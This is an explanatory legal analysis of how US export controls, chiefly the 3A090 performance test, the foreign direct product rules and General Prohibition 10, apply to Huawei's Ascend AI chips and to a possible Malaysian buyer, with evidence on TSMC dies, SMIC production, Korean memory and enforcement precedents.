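3A090 is an entry on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods, software and technology for which BIS sets specific controls. BIS created the entry in October 2022 and simplified it a year later in a rule published in the Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Peter Lichtenbaum, a trade lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, recalls in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that Nvidia had by then designed chips for China that stayed outside the first limits.

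The main test is a chip's total processing performance (TPP). Chip makers usually count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. With speeds stated in that way, the formula is:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090. The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's B200 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so it scores 36,000 in both formats. If a chip's scores differ between formats, the highest one counts.

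| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 800 | 16 | 12,800 | 2.7 |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 7.5 |

For 16-bit numbers, the threshold is 300 trillion operations per second. The 910C would exceed it even if Huawei had overstated the chip's speed by a factor of two. Selling the chip's two dies separately wouldn't have avoided the limit either, since each would score about 6,400, above the limit of 4,800. The formula uses the chip's theoretical maximum speed, so the lower speeds of real programs don't affect the result.

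3A090 can also cover slower chips that score 1,600 or more, if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. The 910C scores far above 4,800, so this second test doesn't matter for it.

BIS still uses TPP. Its November 2026 chip rule lets a data centre provide up to 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies without a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 940 Ascend 910C chips would reach that limit.

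The performance calculation is the strongest part of the US argument because anyone can repeat it with Huawei's own figures. But a high performance score alone does not give the United States authority over a chip.

### How a Chinese chip comes under US rules

The United States bases its claim to control Ascend chips on its foreign direct product rules. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a "direct product" as the immediate result of using a technology or a piece of software. A chip designed with controlled American software may therefore count as a direct product of that software, even if it contains no American parts.

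BIS relies mainly on the advanced computing version of the rule, which is set out in its *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. To be covered, a chip must meet the 3A090 thresholds. It must also either be made directly with listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or come from a plant that is itself, or has a "major component" that is, a direct product of listed American technology or software.

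A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Even a machine built in Japan or the Netherlands can count if its manufacturer used the listed American technology to make it. A modern chip factory needs many kinds of machine, so a Chinese plant could replace nearly all its foreign equipment and still make chips that are subject to the EAR.

The rule also has a destination test. The November 2024 version covered chips going to China and certain other countries, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. It also covered technology that such a company had developed for making chips. Delivering 910Cs to Huawei would have met this test whether the factory was in Taiwan or Shanghai.

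The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, expanded the destination test, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the rule, but it repealed most of it only in November 2026. The repeal kept the worldwide scope of the advanced computing provision, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS's original argument concerns deliveries to a Chinese company and did not need this wider scope, but the wider scope makes it harder to argue that a 910C stops being subject to the EAR once a Malaysian company owns it.

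BIS also has a version of the foreign direct product rule for companies marked with certain footnotes on the Entity List. It created this version for Huawei and extended it in 2022 to Chinese organisations allegedly involved in advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. Huawei has footnote 1, and the organisations added in 2022 have footnote 4.

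The Entity List version has no performance threshold. It covers any foreign-made item produced with the listed American technology, software or equipment if the supplier knows that a marked company is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into something that company makes, buys or orders. A Huawei phone processor could therefore be subject to the EAR even if it were much too slow to meet the 3A090 thresholds. BIS limited its 2025 guidance to chips that meet those thresholds, but it cited both versions of the rule. Even if Huawei showed that one version didn't cover the 910C, BIS could still rely on the other.

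### The licences that BIS believes were missing

An item can be subject to the EAR and still be perfectly legal to sell. Not every transaction in such an item needs a licence, so BIS also has to show that somebody should have applied for one. In its guidance, BIS gives three situations in which a licence was probably necessary:

- The Chinese designer sent the chip's design files to the factory.
- The factory sent the finished chip to the designer or to another Chinese seller.
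- A company with footnote 1 or 4 on the Entity List took part in a transaction involving the chip's development or production.

The first two can take place entirely inside China. If Huawei sends files from its headquarters in Shenzhen to a factory in Shanghai, that is an in-country transfer under the EAR. On BIS's reading, Huawei needs US government permission for it. The rule covers the files because a Chinese company developed them, probably with American software, to make a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds.

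A factory outside China would have faced the same requirement, because it would have received the design files from a Chinese company and then exported a controlled chip to a Chinese company. BIS says its reasoning covers chips made inside or outside China, so it can apply the presumption without establishing where a given 910C was made.

The third situation applies to Huawei almost automatically, because Huawei designs, orders and sells the Ascend chips and has a footnote 1 designation on the Entity List. Any one of the three situations would be a violation without a licence.

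BIS doesn't state in the guidance whether it ever granted a licence for the 910C. It wrote that the chip's design or production probably involved a violation "unless such authorization was obtained". The wording is odd because BIS issues these licences and should know what it has approved, but it may be explained by US law, which generally requires BIS to keep licence applications confidential. Lichtenbaum writes that such licences are generally not available for China or for Chinese AI development, so Huawei is very unlikely to have had one.

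The guidance contains no evidence about particular machines, software or deliveries, so the soundness of the presumption depends on the facts about Huawei's suppliers, some of which are public.

### What General Prohibition 10 forbids

GP10 is the last of ten general prohibitions in BIS's *Part 736*. It works rather like a law against handling stolen goods, under which someone who had no part in a theft can still commit an offence by buying a car they know was stolen. In GP10, the car is an item subject to the EAR and the theft is an export violation.

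The forbidden activities include buying, ordering, selling, financing, transporting, storing, lending, using and servicing the item. In Malaysia's sovereign AI project, the restrictions could affect Telekom Malaysia, which would buy and use the chips, as well as any bank that financed them, the freight company that carried them and any contractor that maintained them. Lichtenbaum notes that a separate EAR provision forbids negotiating to make such activities easier.

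General Prohibition 10 (GP10) has no nationality limit, unlike General Prohibition 7, which applies expressly to "U.S. persons" who support weapons programmes and certain military intelligence work. BIS needs no American connection beyond the one the foreign direct product rules provide, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell.

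The EAR's licence exceptions allow some controlled exports without an application, but none of them applies to GP10. A buyer would need BIS's specific permission, which Crowell calls a separate waiver.

Each new use of a chip can be a violation, as well as the original purchase. Hughes Hubbard (2025), another law firm, advised data centres that wanted to comply with US rules to stop using the chips until the supplier confirmed that BIS had authorised them, or until someone obtained that authorisation. An operator that installed 910Cs before May 2025, unaware of any violation, would therefore have risked breaking the rules if it kept using them after learning of the guidance.

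According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have gone further in conversations with industry groups, saying they would regard most activities connected with an advanced Chinese chip as raising a GP10 issue. Their examples included supplying a part that someone else will build into a server containing such a chip, and updating software that runs on such a server if the software supports the use of the chip.

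Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this reading unclear, because a company that supplies another part of the server arguably does not use or service the Chinese chip. Even so, an American supplier of storage or networking equipment might refuse to sell to a data centre with Ascend servers, since losing one customer would cost it much less than a dispute with BIS. Telekom Malaysia could then find it harder to run Huawei and American systems side by side.

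### How the guidance is meant to create knowledge

GP10 applies only to someone who knows of the violation, but the EAR define knowledge broadly. It includes both certainty that something is the case and "an awareness of a high probability" that it is. BIS may infer such awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so a buyer gains little by not asking Huawei where it had the chips made.

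Before May 2025, a Malaysian company could have said it knew nothing about Huawei's suppliers. By publishing the guidance, BIS told the whole industry that the chips were probably made in violation of US rules. Lichtenbaum concludes that BIS has "effectively ensured" that the knowledge requirement is met. On that view, a company may be liable if it deals in the chips and cannot show that BIS authorised their production. BIS had used the same method against aircraft flown to Russia.

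The agency more often does this privately. It can notify a company by "is informed" letter that a particular export needs a licence. Nvidia disclosed in 2025 that BIS had told it to obtain licences for sales of its H20 chip to China. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) compares the guidance to an industry-wide "is informed" letter. With public guidance, BIS could reach buyers it had not identified.

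The guidance leaves a small gap. BIS finds a "high probability" that a licence was required but says only that a violation was "likely", while the definition of knowledge requires awareness of a high probability of a violation. The gap disappears if one assumes that BIS never granted the licence, and few buyers would want to rely on its having done so.

The Malaysian government would also struggle to claim that it had missed the document. Eight days after BIS published it, MITI promised to comply with "emerging guidance" from regulators. Malaysian officials would have a stronger case if they argued that BIS's reasoning was wrong in fact or in law.

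A buyer can try to rebut the presumption of knowledge, but Crowell expects this to be hard in practice. The useful evidence would be a BIS licence, or proof that no listed American technology, software or equipment was used to make the chip. Huawei and its suppliers hold most of that information.

### The supplier check and the testing exception

BIS tells prospective buyers to ask their supplier about two authorisations before they do anything GP10 covers. One is for the transfer of production technology from the chip's designer to the factory, and the other is for the delivery of the chip from the factory to the designer or another supplier. The transfer and the delivery are the first two of the three situations in which BIS thinks a licence was necessary.

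A buyer of the 910C would have to put these questions to Huawei, which could not produce a licence it had never received. Huawei might answer that it didn't need one because the chip is outside the EAR, but the check BIS describes only allows for confirming that an authorisation exists. A buyer who accepted Huawei's answer would be trusting the seller over the US regulator.

Huawei also has a legal reason not to cooperate. According to Freshfields, China based its threat against anyone who helped carry out the US measures on its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A Chinese supplier that filled in compliance forms for BIS's benefit might be accused of giving such help. The supplier is therefore likely to ignore the check or refuse it, and a refusal would strengthen the case that the buyer knew something was wrong.

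BIS made one exception, promising not to take enforcement action against anyone who obtains an advanced Chinese chip solely to analyse or evaluate its technical capabilities. BIS gives the example of destructive testing, in which engineers take a chip apart or test it until it fails, and refers to the capabilities of "an individual IC" (integrated circuit). The exception lets laboratories and competitors study Huawei's progress, which the US government presumably wants to follow too.

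The Malaysian government was reportedly evaluating the 910C in 2026, but the exception would cover little of what a government normally does before a large purchase. Measuring a single chip's speed would probably qualify, but running ministry software on a trial cluster for several months would be hard to describe as examining an individual chip. The eight-chip server that Skyvast launched in May 2025 would not have qualified either, because it hosted a DeepSeek model for users.

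### How BIS changed its announcement

The Commerce Department used the wording "anywhere in the world" in a press release on 13 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025). It replaced this with a softer release on 16 May, according to Akin Gump.

The current version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May, and nothing in it indicates the change.

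China objected to both versions. On 19 May its commerce ministry acknowledged that the United States had adjusted the press release but said the guidance remained discriminatory and distorted the market, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The ministry said it had protested through official channels after the first announcement, and it accused the United States of violating the consensus the two countries had just reached at trade talks in Geneva.

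China's protest may have prompted the revision, or government lawyers may have wanted the release to match the law. The phrase "anywhere in the world violates" was too strong because GP10 requires both a violation and knowledge of it. A user who had not read the guidance and had no other reason for suspicion would not necessarily be breaking the rule.

The US government's softer release dropped a sentence that China found provocative and that the US regulation did not fully support, but the change made little difference to buyers. The guidance still contains the presumption against the three named chips, the claim to cover people abroad and the threat of fines and imprisonment. Crowell published its analysis on 19 May, three days after the revision, and still told clients that the guidance amounted to a prohibition on using, selling or financing the chips.

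### Does the guidance still apply, and does it cover the Ascend 950?

There is no public sign that BIS has amended, extended or withdrawn the guidance. A year after its adoption on 13 May 2025, the entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of government measures, *Bureau of Industry and Security guidance on general prohibition 10*, still listed the adoption as the only event. In September 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) treated the warning as current.

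The largest change to US chip controls since then was the rule of 19 November 2026. The summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists new limits on data centres that serve Chinese companies, licence requirements for five countries, stricter presumptions for chip factories and the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The list does not include withdrawal of the GP10 guidance. BIS announced that guidance on the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, but the two were separate documents, so repealing the rule does not cancel the guidance.

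The November rule may have added to Malaysia's difficulties with Huawei. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, unless they are going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS introduced the requirement because it saw a high risk that chips would be diverted from Malaysia, and it probably had American chips in mind. But if the 910C is subject to the EAR and falls under 3A090, as BIS maintains, shipping 910Cs from China to Telekom Malaysia would seem to require a licence too.

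That is an inference from the two documents, and BIS has not publicly applied the November rule to a Huawei sale. If it did, its case would no longer have to rest only on what happened between Huawei and its factories. The missing licence would be for the delivery to Malaysia itself, and a Malaysian buyer could not plausibly deny knowing about that delivery. BIS would still have to show that the chip was made with listed American technology, software or equipment.

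The guidance names only the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS called the list illustrative and said it would update it as needed, and Crowell expected more chips to be added. No later version naming more chips has appeared publicly.

BIS's list does not name the Ascend 950, but the agency's reasoning almost certainly extends to it. BIS wrote that all chips from Chinese designers that exceed the 3A090 thresholds are likely to be subject to the EAR, whether or not they are on the list. A Chinese company designed the 950, and the chip's published 8-bit speed gives it a score of at least 8,000, which is lower than the 910C's score but well above the 4,800 threshold.

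BIS has named the 910C but not the 950, which could matter in a dispute because a buyer of 950s could say it did not realise the guidance applied. That excuse would be weak for a telecoms company, whose engineers could easily do the calculation (1,000 times 8). It might work better for a bank or a freight company that had no reason to know the chip's speed.

Switching to another Chinese brand would not free Malaysia from the restrictions, because the guidance covers every chip above the thresholds that was designed or produced by a company based in China or owned by a parent there. Other Chinese makers may not have Huawei's footnote on the Entity List, in which case one of BIS's arguments would not apply to them. The advanced computing rule would still apply to any maker that used the listed American software or had its chips made on the listed equipment.

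## Were the Ascend chips made in breach of US rules?

The Ascend chips were very probably made in breach of US rules, although no US authority has publicly proved it. The evidence is strongest for chips that contain silicon made in Taiwan, because that silicon almost certainly reached Huawei through an intermediary after the United States had cut off the supply. For chips with silicon made in China, the US case depends on foreign equipment in factories that BIS can't inspect. Memory from South Korea is a further problem.

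### The dies from TSMC

A die is the piece of silicon inside a chip package that does the computing. Huawei designs its own dies, but until 2020 it paid Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, to make the most advanced ones. That year the United States blocked Huawei from getting semiconductors made with US technology or software, and TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, according to Fortune (2024).

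In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B. A year later it found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Bloomberg wrote that "at least some" of Huawei's leading chips contained foreign components. That qualifier is justified because a few samples can't show what is inside hundreds of thousands of chips.

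TSMC did not dispute the finding. It said the dies in the 910C appeared to be the type TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and shipping that chip, according to a forum copy of Bloomberg's article, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*. TSMC also said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

TSMC's answer undermines the most innocent explanation, that Huawei was using up dies it had bought lawfully before the 2020 cut-off. If TSMC halted production of the chip only after the October 2024 analysis, it was still making the chip long after it stopped supplying Huawei, so somebody else must have ordered it.

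### Sophgo

The suspected buyer is Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Two unnamed people told Reuters that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the Ascend 910B (Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China advanced chips that could be used for AI (Claims Journal, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, carrying the Reuters text).

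Sophgo said it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei", according to Data Center Dynamics. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Sophgo also said it had given TSMC evidence that it had nothing to do with the investigation. TSMC has not publicly cleared Sophgo.

BIS put Sophgo and 15 other companies on the Entity List on 16 January 2025. The reasons given in BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) include support for Chinese weapons and surveillance technology, sales to Chinese public security agencies and "a risk of diversion to Huawei". BIS did not write that Sophgo had diverted anything, and it did not have to do so to list the company.

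American politicians have been blunter. *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) calls Sophgo a Huawei front company that obtained "millions" of dies in 2023 and 2024. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar accusation, without naming Sophgo, in a letter to BIS that July. These statements add little independent evidence. Warren's letter cites Reuters on this point (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), and an earlier committee letter cites TechInsights and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

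Sophgo was not on the Entity List when TSMC made the dies, so TSMC did not need a licence just because Sophgo was the buyer. But each die in a 910C is fast enough on its own to meet the current 3A090 threshold, which took effect in November 2023. From then on, TSMC needed a licence to send such a die to any Chinese buyer. The 2020 Huawei rule would also cover earlier deliveries if the supplier knew they were for Huawei.

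TSMC may not have known. It says in its 2025 annual report that foundries (contract chipmakers) may be unable to verify a chip's performance independently and have limited means of seeing where it ends up. That may help TSMC argue for a smaller penalty, but it doesn't help a later owner of the chip. If Sophgo bought the dies for Huawei, Sophgo knew, and its delivery to Huawei was a violation whatever TSMC believed.

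Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, seems to take a stricter view of the manufacturer's duty. According to Warren's letter, he testified in July 2026 that a manufacturer that provided advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls.

### How many dies, and what happened to TSMC?

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis puts the total at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two dies each. Neither figure comes from published shipping records, but even the lower one is far too large to be an isolated batch.

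Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US inquiry. The maximum fine is normally twice the value of the transactions, so one that size would imply at least $500 million of unlawful sales.

By early December 2026, no settlement, penalty or charge had been made public. In its annual report, published early that year, TSMC disclosed that it had told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 about a possible diversion and had been answering their requests since. The only material legal proceeding it listed was a patent dispute.

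The US government may be reluctant to punish a company that makes Nvidia's chips and is building factories in Arizona. It has instead tightened the rules for foundries. Under BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), a foundry needs a licence to export certain advanced chips unless the chip's designer is approved or an eligible packaging company verifies the transistor count. Under a stricter rule from November 2026, foundries can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to judge a chip's performance, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026).

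BIS has said publicly that Ascend chips are probably the product of a violation of US rules, but it has not publicly concluded the one case in which the manufacturer is cooperating.

### Production at SMIC

After losing TSMC in 2020, Huawei had the Ascend die redesigned for the factories of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. Huawei has said that all its advanced chips come from SMIC, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and has denied ever bringing the 910B to market, according to heise online. The teardowns contradict the first statement, and the second is hard to believe because TechInsights had a 910B to examine.

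Even if Huawei's account were true, the legal problem would remain, because SMIC would also need a US licence to make chips for Huawei on equipment that the 2020 rule covers.

SMIC has American machines. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American chip-equipment maker, agreed to pay more than $252 million over 56 unlawful re-exports to SMIC, worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020, so its suppliers need licences too.

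The settlement does not show that those machines made Ascend dies. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC mostly makes other products and uses a relatively small share of its capacity for Ascend. No public record links a particular American machine to an Ascend die.

But BIS can make its case without showing that SMIC used smuggled tools. Even if SMIC bought every tool lawfully, before the controls or under licence, its chips for Huawei would still need separate permission, which BIS very probably never gave.

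Huawei's best defence would be that the chips were made without the listed American technology. It has set up a toolmaking company, SiCarrier, and is expanding its own factories, according to The Decoder. But SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that SMIC was still expanding with foreign tools, and the US rule can also cover Dutch and Japanese machines. The 910C is very unlikely to have been made without any American, Dutch or Japanese machines.

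That conclusion rests on general knowledge of the industry. In a contested case, BIS would have to support it with evidence about a Chinese factory whose operator has strong reasons not to cooperate. SMIC has not publicly explained which equipment it uses for Ascend chips or whether it holds a licence to make them. SMIC denied having ties to the Chinese military when the United States restricted it in 2020.

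### The memory from South Korea

An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. TechInsights found HBM from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, in the 910C. The memory was an older generation, HBM2E, and both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to the Particle.news summary *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

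Chinese companies stockpiled about 11.4 million Samsung HBM stacks before a later cut-off, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*, which draws on SemiAnalysis. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would be enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs if Huawei got all of it.

Whether these purchases were legal depends on the date and the buyer. A US rule imposing China-wide controls on HBM took effect on 2 December 2024, with some compliance deadlines at the end of that month, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Before then, a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List could generally buy HBM without a US licence.

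Huawei could not lawfully buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in early 2024. The 2020 rule applies to Korean memory as well as Taiwanese processors, because Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment in their factories. An intermediary could have bought HBM lawfully at that time and then broken US law by passing it to Huawei. According to TrendForce, CSIS reported in March 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for more than a year of production.

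Purchases from before the 2020 cut-off explain little of this, because SK Hynix began mass production of HBM2E only in July 2020, which left Huawei about ten weeks to buy it directly. Still, the evidence about the memory is weaker than that about the TSMC dies, because nobody has publicly identified an intermediary and BIS has announced no case.

The memory matters most for chips with SMIC dies. A 910C "made in China" probably still contains Korean HBM, unless Huawei has found a Chinese replacement. BIS extended its 2025 warning to "boards, servers, or assemblies" tied to a violation, so a buyer who proved that the processor complied with US rules would still have to show that the memory did too.

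### Could Telekom Malaysia tell which chips it had?

The likely origin of the dies depends on how much of the TSMC stock is left. SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025, and Particle.news carries a reported target for 2026. If every chip except the 910C uses one die, Huawei would need roughly this many:

| Year | Ascend chips | Dies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000, mostly 910B | At least 0.5 million |
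| 2025 | 653,000 of the 910C and 152,000 others | 1.5 million |
| 2026 (target) | 600,000 of the 910C | 1.2 million |

The total of 3.2 million exceeds the estimated TSMC stock of 2.9 million, even before production losses. SemiAnalysis expected in September 2025 that the stock would run out within nine months. But the 2026 target was reportedly double the previous year's output, which would mean Huawei made only about 300,000 910Cs in 2025. In that case, the TSMC dies could have lasted through 2026. Chips delivered to Malaysia in 2027 would probably contain SMIC dies, but a mixed shipment is quite possible.

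The origin of the newer Ascend 950 is clearer. Epoch AI, a research group, expects the chip to rely much more heavily on SMIC, and thinks Huawei probably gave it smaller dies so that fewer would be lost to defects.

Telekom Malaysia could not identify the foundry by running software on a 910C. It could pay a laboratory to open a few chips and examine the silicon, as TechInsights did, and BIS's exception for technical analysis might cover the work. But the examination usually destroys the chip, and testing a few would not show where the rest came from. Huawei presumably knows which dies went into which chips, but its account is hard to rely on because it claims that everything comes from SMIC.

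A test would also do Telekom Malaysia little good. If it revealed TSMC dies, the company would hold chips whose history BIS can document with teardowns and TSMC's records, without China's help. If it revealed SMIC dies, the company could demand proof that American technology was involved, but would have no proof of its own that the chips were lawful.

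## Could a Malaysian buyer be punished under US law?

BIS could try to punish a Malaysian buyer of Ascend chips, because its rules are broad enough to cover both companies and ministries. But it is not publicly known to have penalised anyone for buying or using these chips. To win a contested case, it would need evidence that somebody broke US rules in making or delivering the chips and that the buyer knew. Cutting the buyer off from American technology could require less proof and do more damage than a fine.

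### Does US law bind a Malaysian company or ministry?

On paper, US law binds both Malaysian companies and government bodies. BIS addressed its 2025 guidance to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad". In BIS's *Part 772*, which defines terms used in the EAR, a "person" can be a citizen of any foreign country, any firm, or "any government, government agency, government department, or government commission". Telekom Malaysia is a firm, the Ministry of Digital is a government department, and MCMC, the regulator in charge of the sovereign AI project, is a commission.

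Congress defined "person" similarly broadly in the Export Control Reform Act. In the copy on CustomsMobile, the term includes "any government or agency thereof", as well as financial institutions, insurers and guarantors. Malaysia's lawyers would therefore struggle to argue that BIS had defined the word more broadly than Congress allowed.

A foreign government can still claim immunity in an American court, because US law generally shields foreign states from lawsuits, except over commercial activity. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled that the main immunity statute did not protect Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank accused of helping Iran evade sanctions, from criminal prosecution. Immunity would probably be little help to Telekom Malaysia, a listed company that sells telecoms services, but a ministry would have a much better claim. However, BIS can put a foreign government body on the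 Entity List without going to court, as it did with police bureaus in the Chinese region of Xinjiang in 2019.

### The objections to the US claim

A buyer could object that the BIS document is only guidance. BIS did not write a new rule in May 2025, and it can't make a chip unlawful by announcing that somebody probably broke the law in making it. BIS's best reply is that it didn't need a new rule, because General Prohibition 10 (GP10) had been in the EAR since the 1990s. BIS used the guidance to tell buyers about facts that could make them liable.

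That reply addresses the buyer's knowledge but doesn't prove the original violation. In a contested civil case, BIS would have to persuade an administrative law judge that a violation was more likely than not, and the word "likely" in its guidance would not be enough. Its evidence would be stronger for chips with TSMC dies than for those with SMIC dies.

A Malaysian operator that rejected US jurisdiction on principle might receive a penalty without BIS having to prove where the chips came from, because the judge can treat BIS's allegations as true if a company doesn't answer the charges. Getting a US court to strike down the guidance in advance would also be hard, because Congress exempted most BIS decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies.

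Another objection is that the United States has no right to regulate a sale between China and Malaysia. Countries normally regulate what happens on their own territory and what their own citizens and companies do. If Huawei delivered chips to Telekom Malaysia in Kuala Lumpur, neither the seller, the buyer nor the place of delivery would be American.

The US government would answer that it controls the item, wherever it goes and whoever owns it. Congress clearly had foreign transactions in mind, since the Act's definition of "reexport" includes a shipment from one foreign country to another. An American judge would probably accept that the law applies abroad, but would still have to decide whether the 910C is subject to it.

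The US argument is likely to be less persuasive outside the United States. A 910C may never have been in the US or contained an American part, so its only connection to the US may be the software and machines used to make it. Malaysia has also rejected this sort of claim before. In 2024 its home minister told visiting US Treasury officials that Malaysia recognised only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. The same reasoning could apply to export controls, although they are not sanctions.

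Other governments have successfully resisted such claims. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and the United States cut several of the companies off from American goods. Reagan lifted the restrictions within five months. Malaysia has less influence in Washington than Britain and France had, and depends heavily on American chips for its data centres.

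Lichtenbaum, the former Commerce Department official, has a narrower complaint about BIS's informal view that GP10 also covers suppliers of other server parts and software updates. The legal basis for this view is unclear, so Lichtenbaum wants BIS to publish its interpretation and legal reasoning.

BIS could reply that GP10 forbids servicing an item "in whole or in part", and that updating the software that operates a chip helps keep it working. That argument is plausible for a driver update, but much less so for a power supply that somebody else later fits into the same server. The criticism would hardly help Telekom Malaysia anyway, since the company would be buying and using the chips itself.

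### The precedent of the Russian aircraft

BIS used to apply GP10 mainly to companies that had reported their own unlawful exports, according to Lichtenbaum. Such a company had to stop dealing with the exported goods until BIS gave it permission. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS began using the rule to warn whole industries about goods that others had exported.

From 24 February 2022, anyone flying an American-made aircraft to Russia needed a BIS licence, as did anyone flying a foreign-made aircraft with more than 25% controlled American content. On 18 March BIS published a list, compiled from public information, of aircraft that had apparently flown there without a licence. International Trade Insights' *BIS Signals Aggressive Enforcement Approach to Russia-Related EAR Violations* (2022) counted nearly 100 Boeings on the list and a Gulfstream owned by the Russian billionaire Roman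 Abramovich.

BIS warned in *Commerce Identifies Aircraft Exported to Russia In Apparent Violation* (2022) that "any person anywhere", even inside Russia, risked breaking US law by refuelling, repairing or supplying parts for a listed aircraft. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the purpose of publishing the list was "to put the world on notice". Even a mechanic in Dubai who had never heard of the original flight could now look up the aircraft.

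On 30 March BIS added 73 aircraft to its list of restricted aircraft and removed 12 that it had authorised to return to their owners in partner countries. By August the list had grown to 183 aircraft and included foreign-made ones for the first time, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds First Foreign-Produced Planes to Restricted Aircraft List* (2022).

Enforcement began within three weeks of the first list, when BIS issued denial orders against Aeroflot, Azur Air and Utair on 7 April. These orders bar a company from transactions in items subject to the EAR. BIS soon issued one against the cargo airline Aviastar too, according to FLYING's *U.S. Targets Russian Cargo Airline Aviastar Over Sanctions Violations*. It based the first three orders partly on GP10, because the airlines had kept flying and maintaining the aircraft after the original violations (*Commerce Department's Orders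 Effectively Ground Major Russian Airlines*).

In June 2024 BIS also fined Sapphire, a Turkish charter firm, $285,000 for flying an American-made Gulfstream into Russia in October 2023 and January 2024 (BIS, 2024). BIS charged it with re-exporting the aircraft without a licence, not with servicing a listed aircraft under GP10.

The aircraft cases show that BIS is willing to enforce GP10 against foreign companies, but they are an imperfect guide to what would happen in Malaysia. The Russian airlines made the unlawful flights themselves, and Sapphire flew its own aircraft into Russia. Telekom Malaysia would be buying goods after somebody else's violation, so it would be more like the mechanic in Dubai, and no one in that position was punished in any of these cases.

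The evidence was also simpler. An aircraft has a serial number, and public records can show when it landed in Moscow, so BIS could point to a particular flight. For the 910C, BIS has published only a presumption about every chip of that model. An airline that flies abroad must also land its aircraft in countries that may cooperate with the United States, while a data centre can stay in Malaysia.

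### Has BIS acted against anyone who uses Ascend chips?

No case against a buyer or user of Ascend chips has become public since BIS issued the guidance in May 2025, so a Malaysian buyer has no precedent from which to estimate the likely penalty. BIS may still bring a case, since it can investigate for years before announcing anything.

BIS has not publicly penalised Chinese users either, although they presumably have nearly all the Ascend chips Huawei has sold. BIS may see little point in fining Chinese companies that are already cut off from much American technology. The Malaysian government would be a more important target, because other governments would watch whether it could ignore the warning without consequences.

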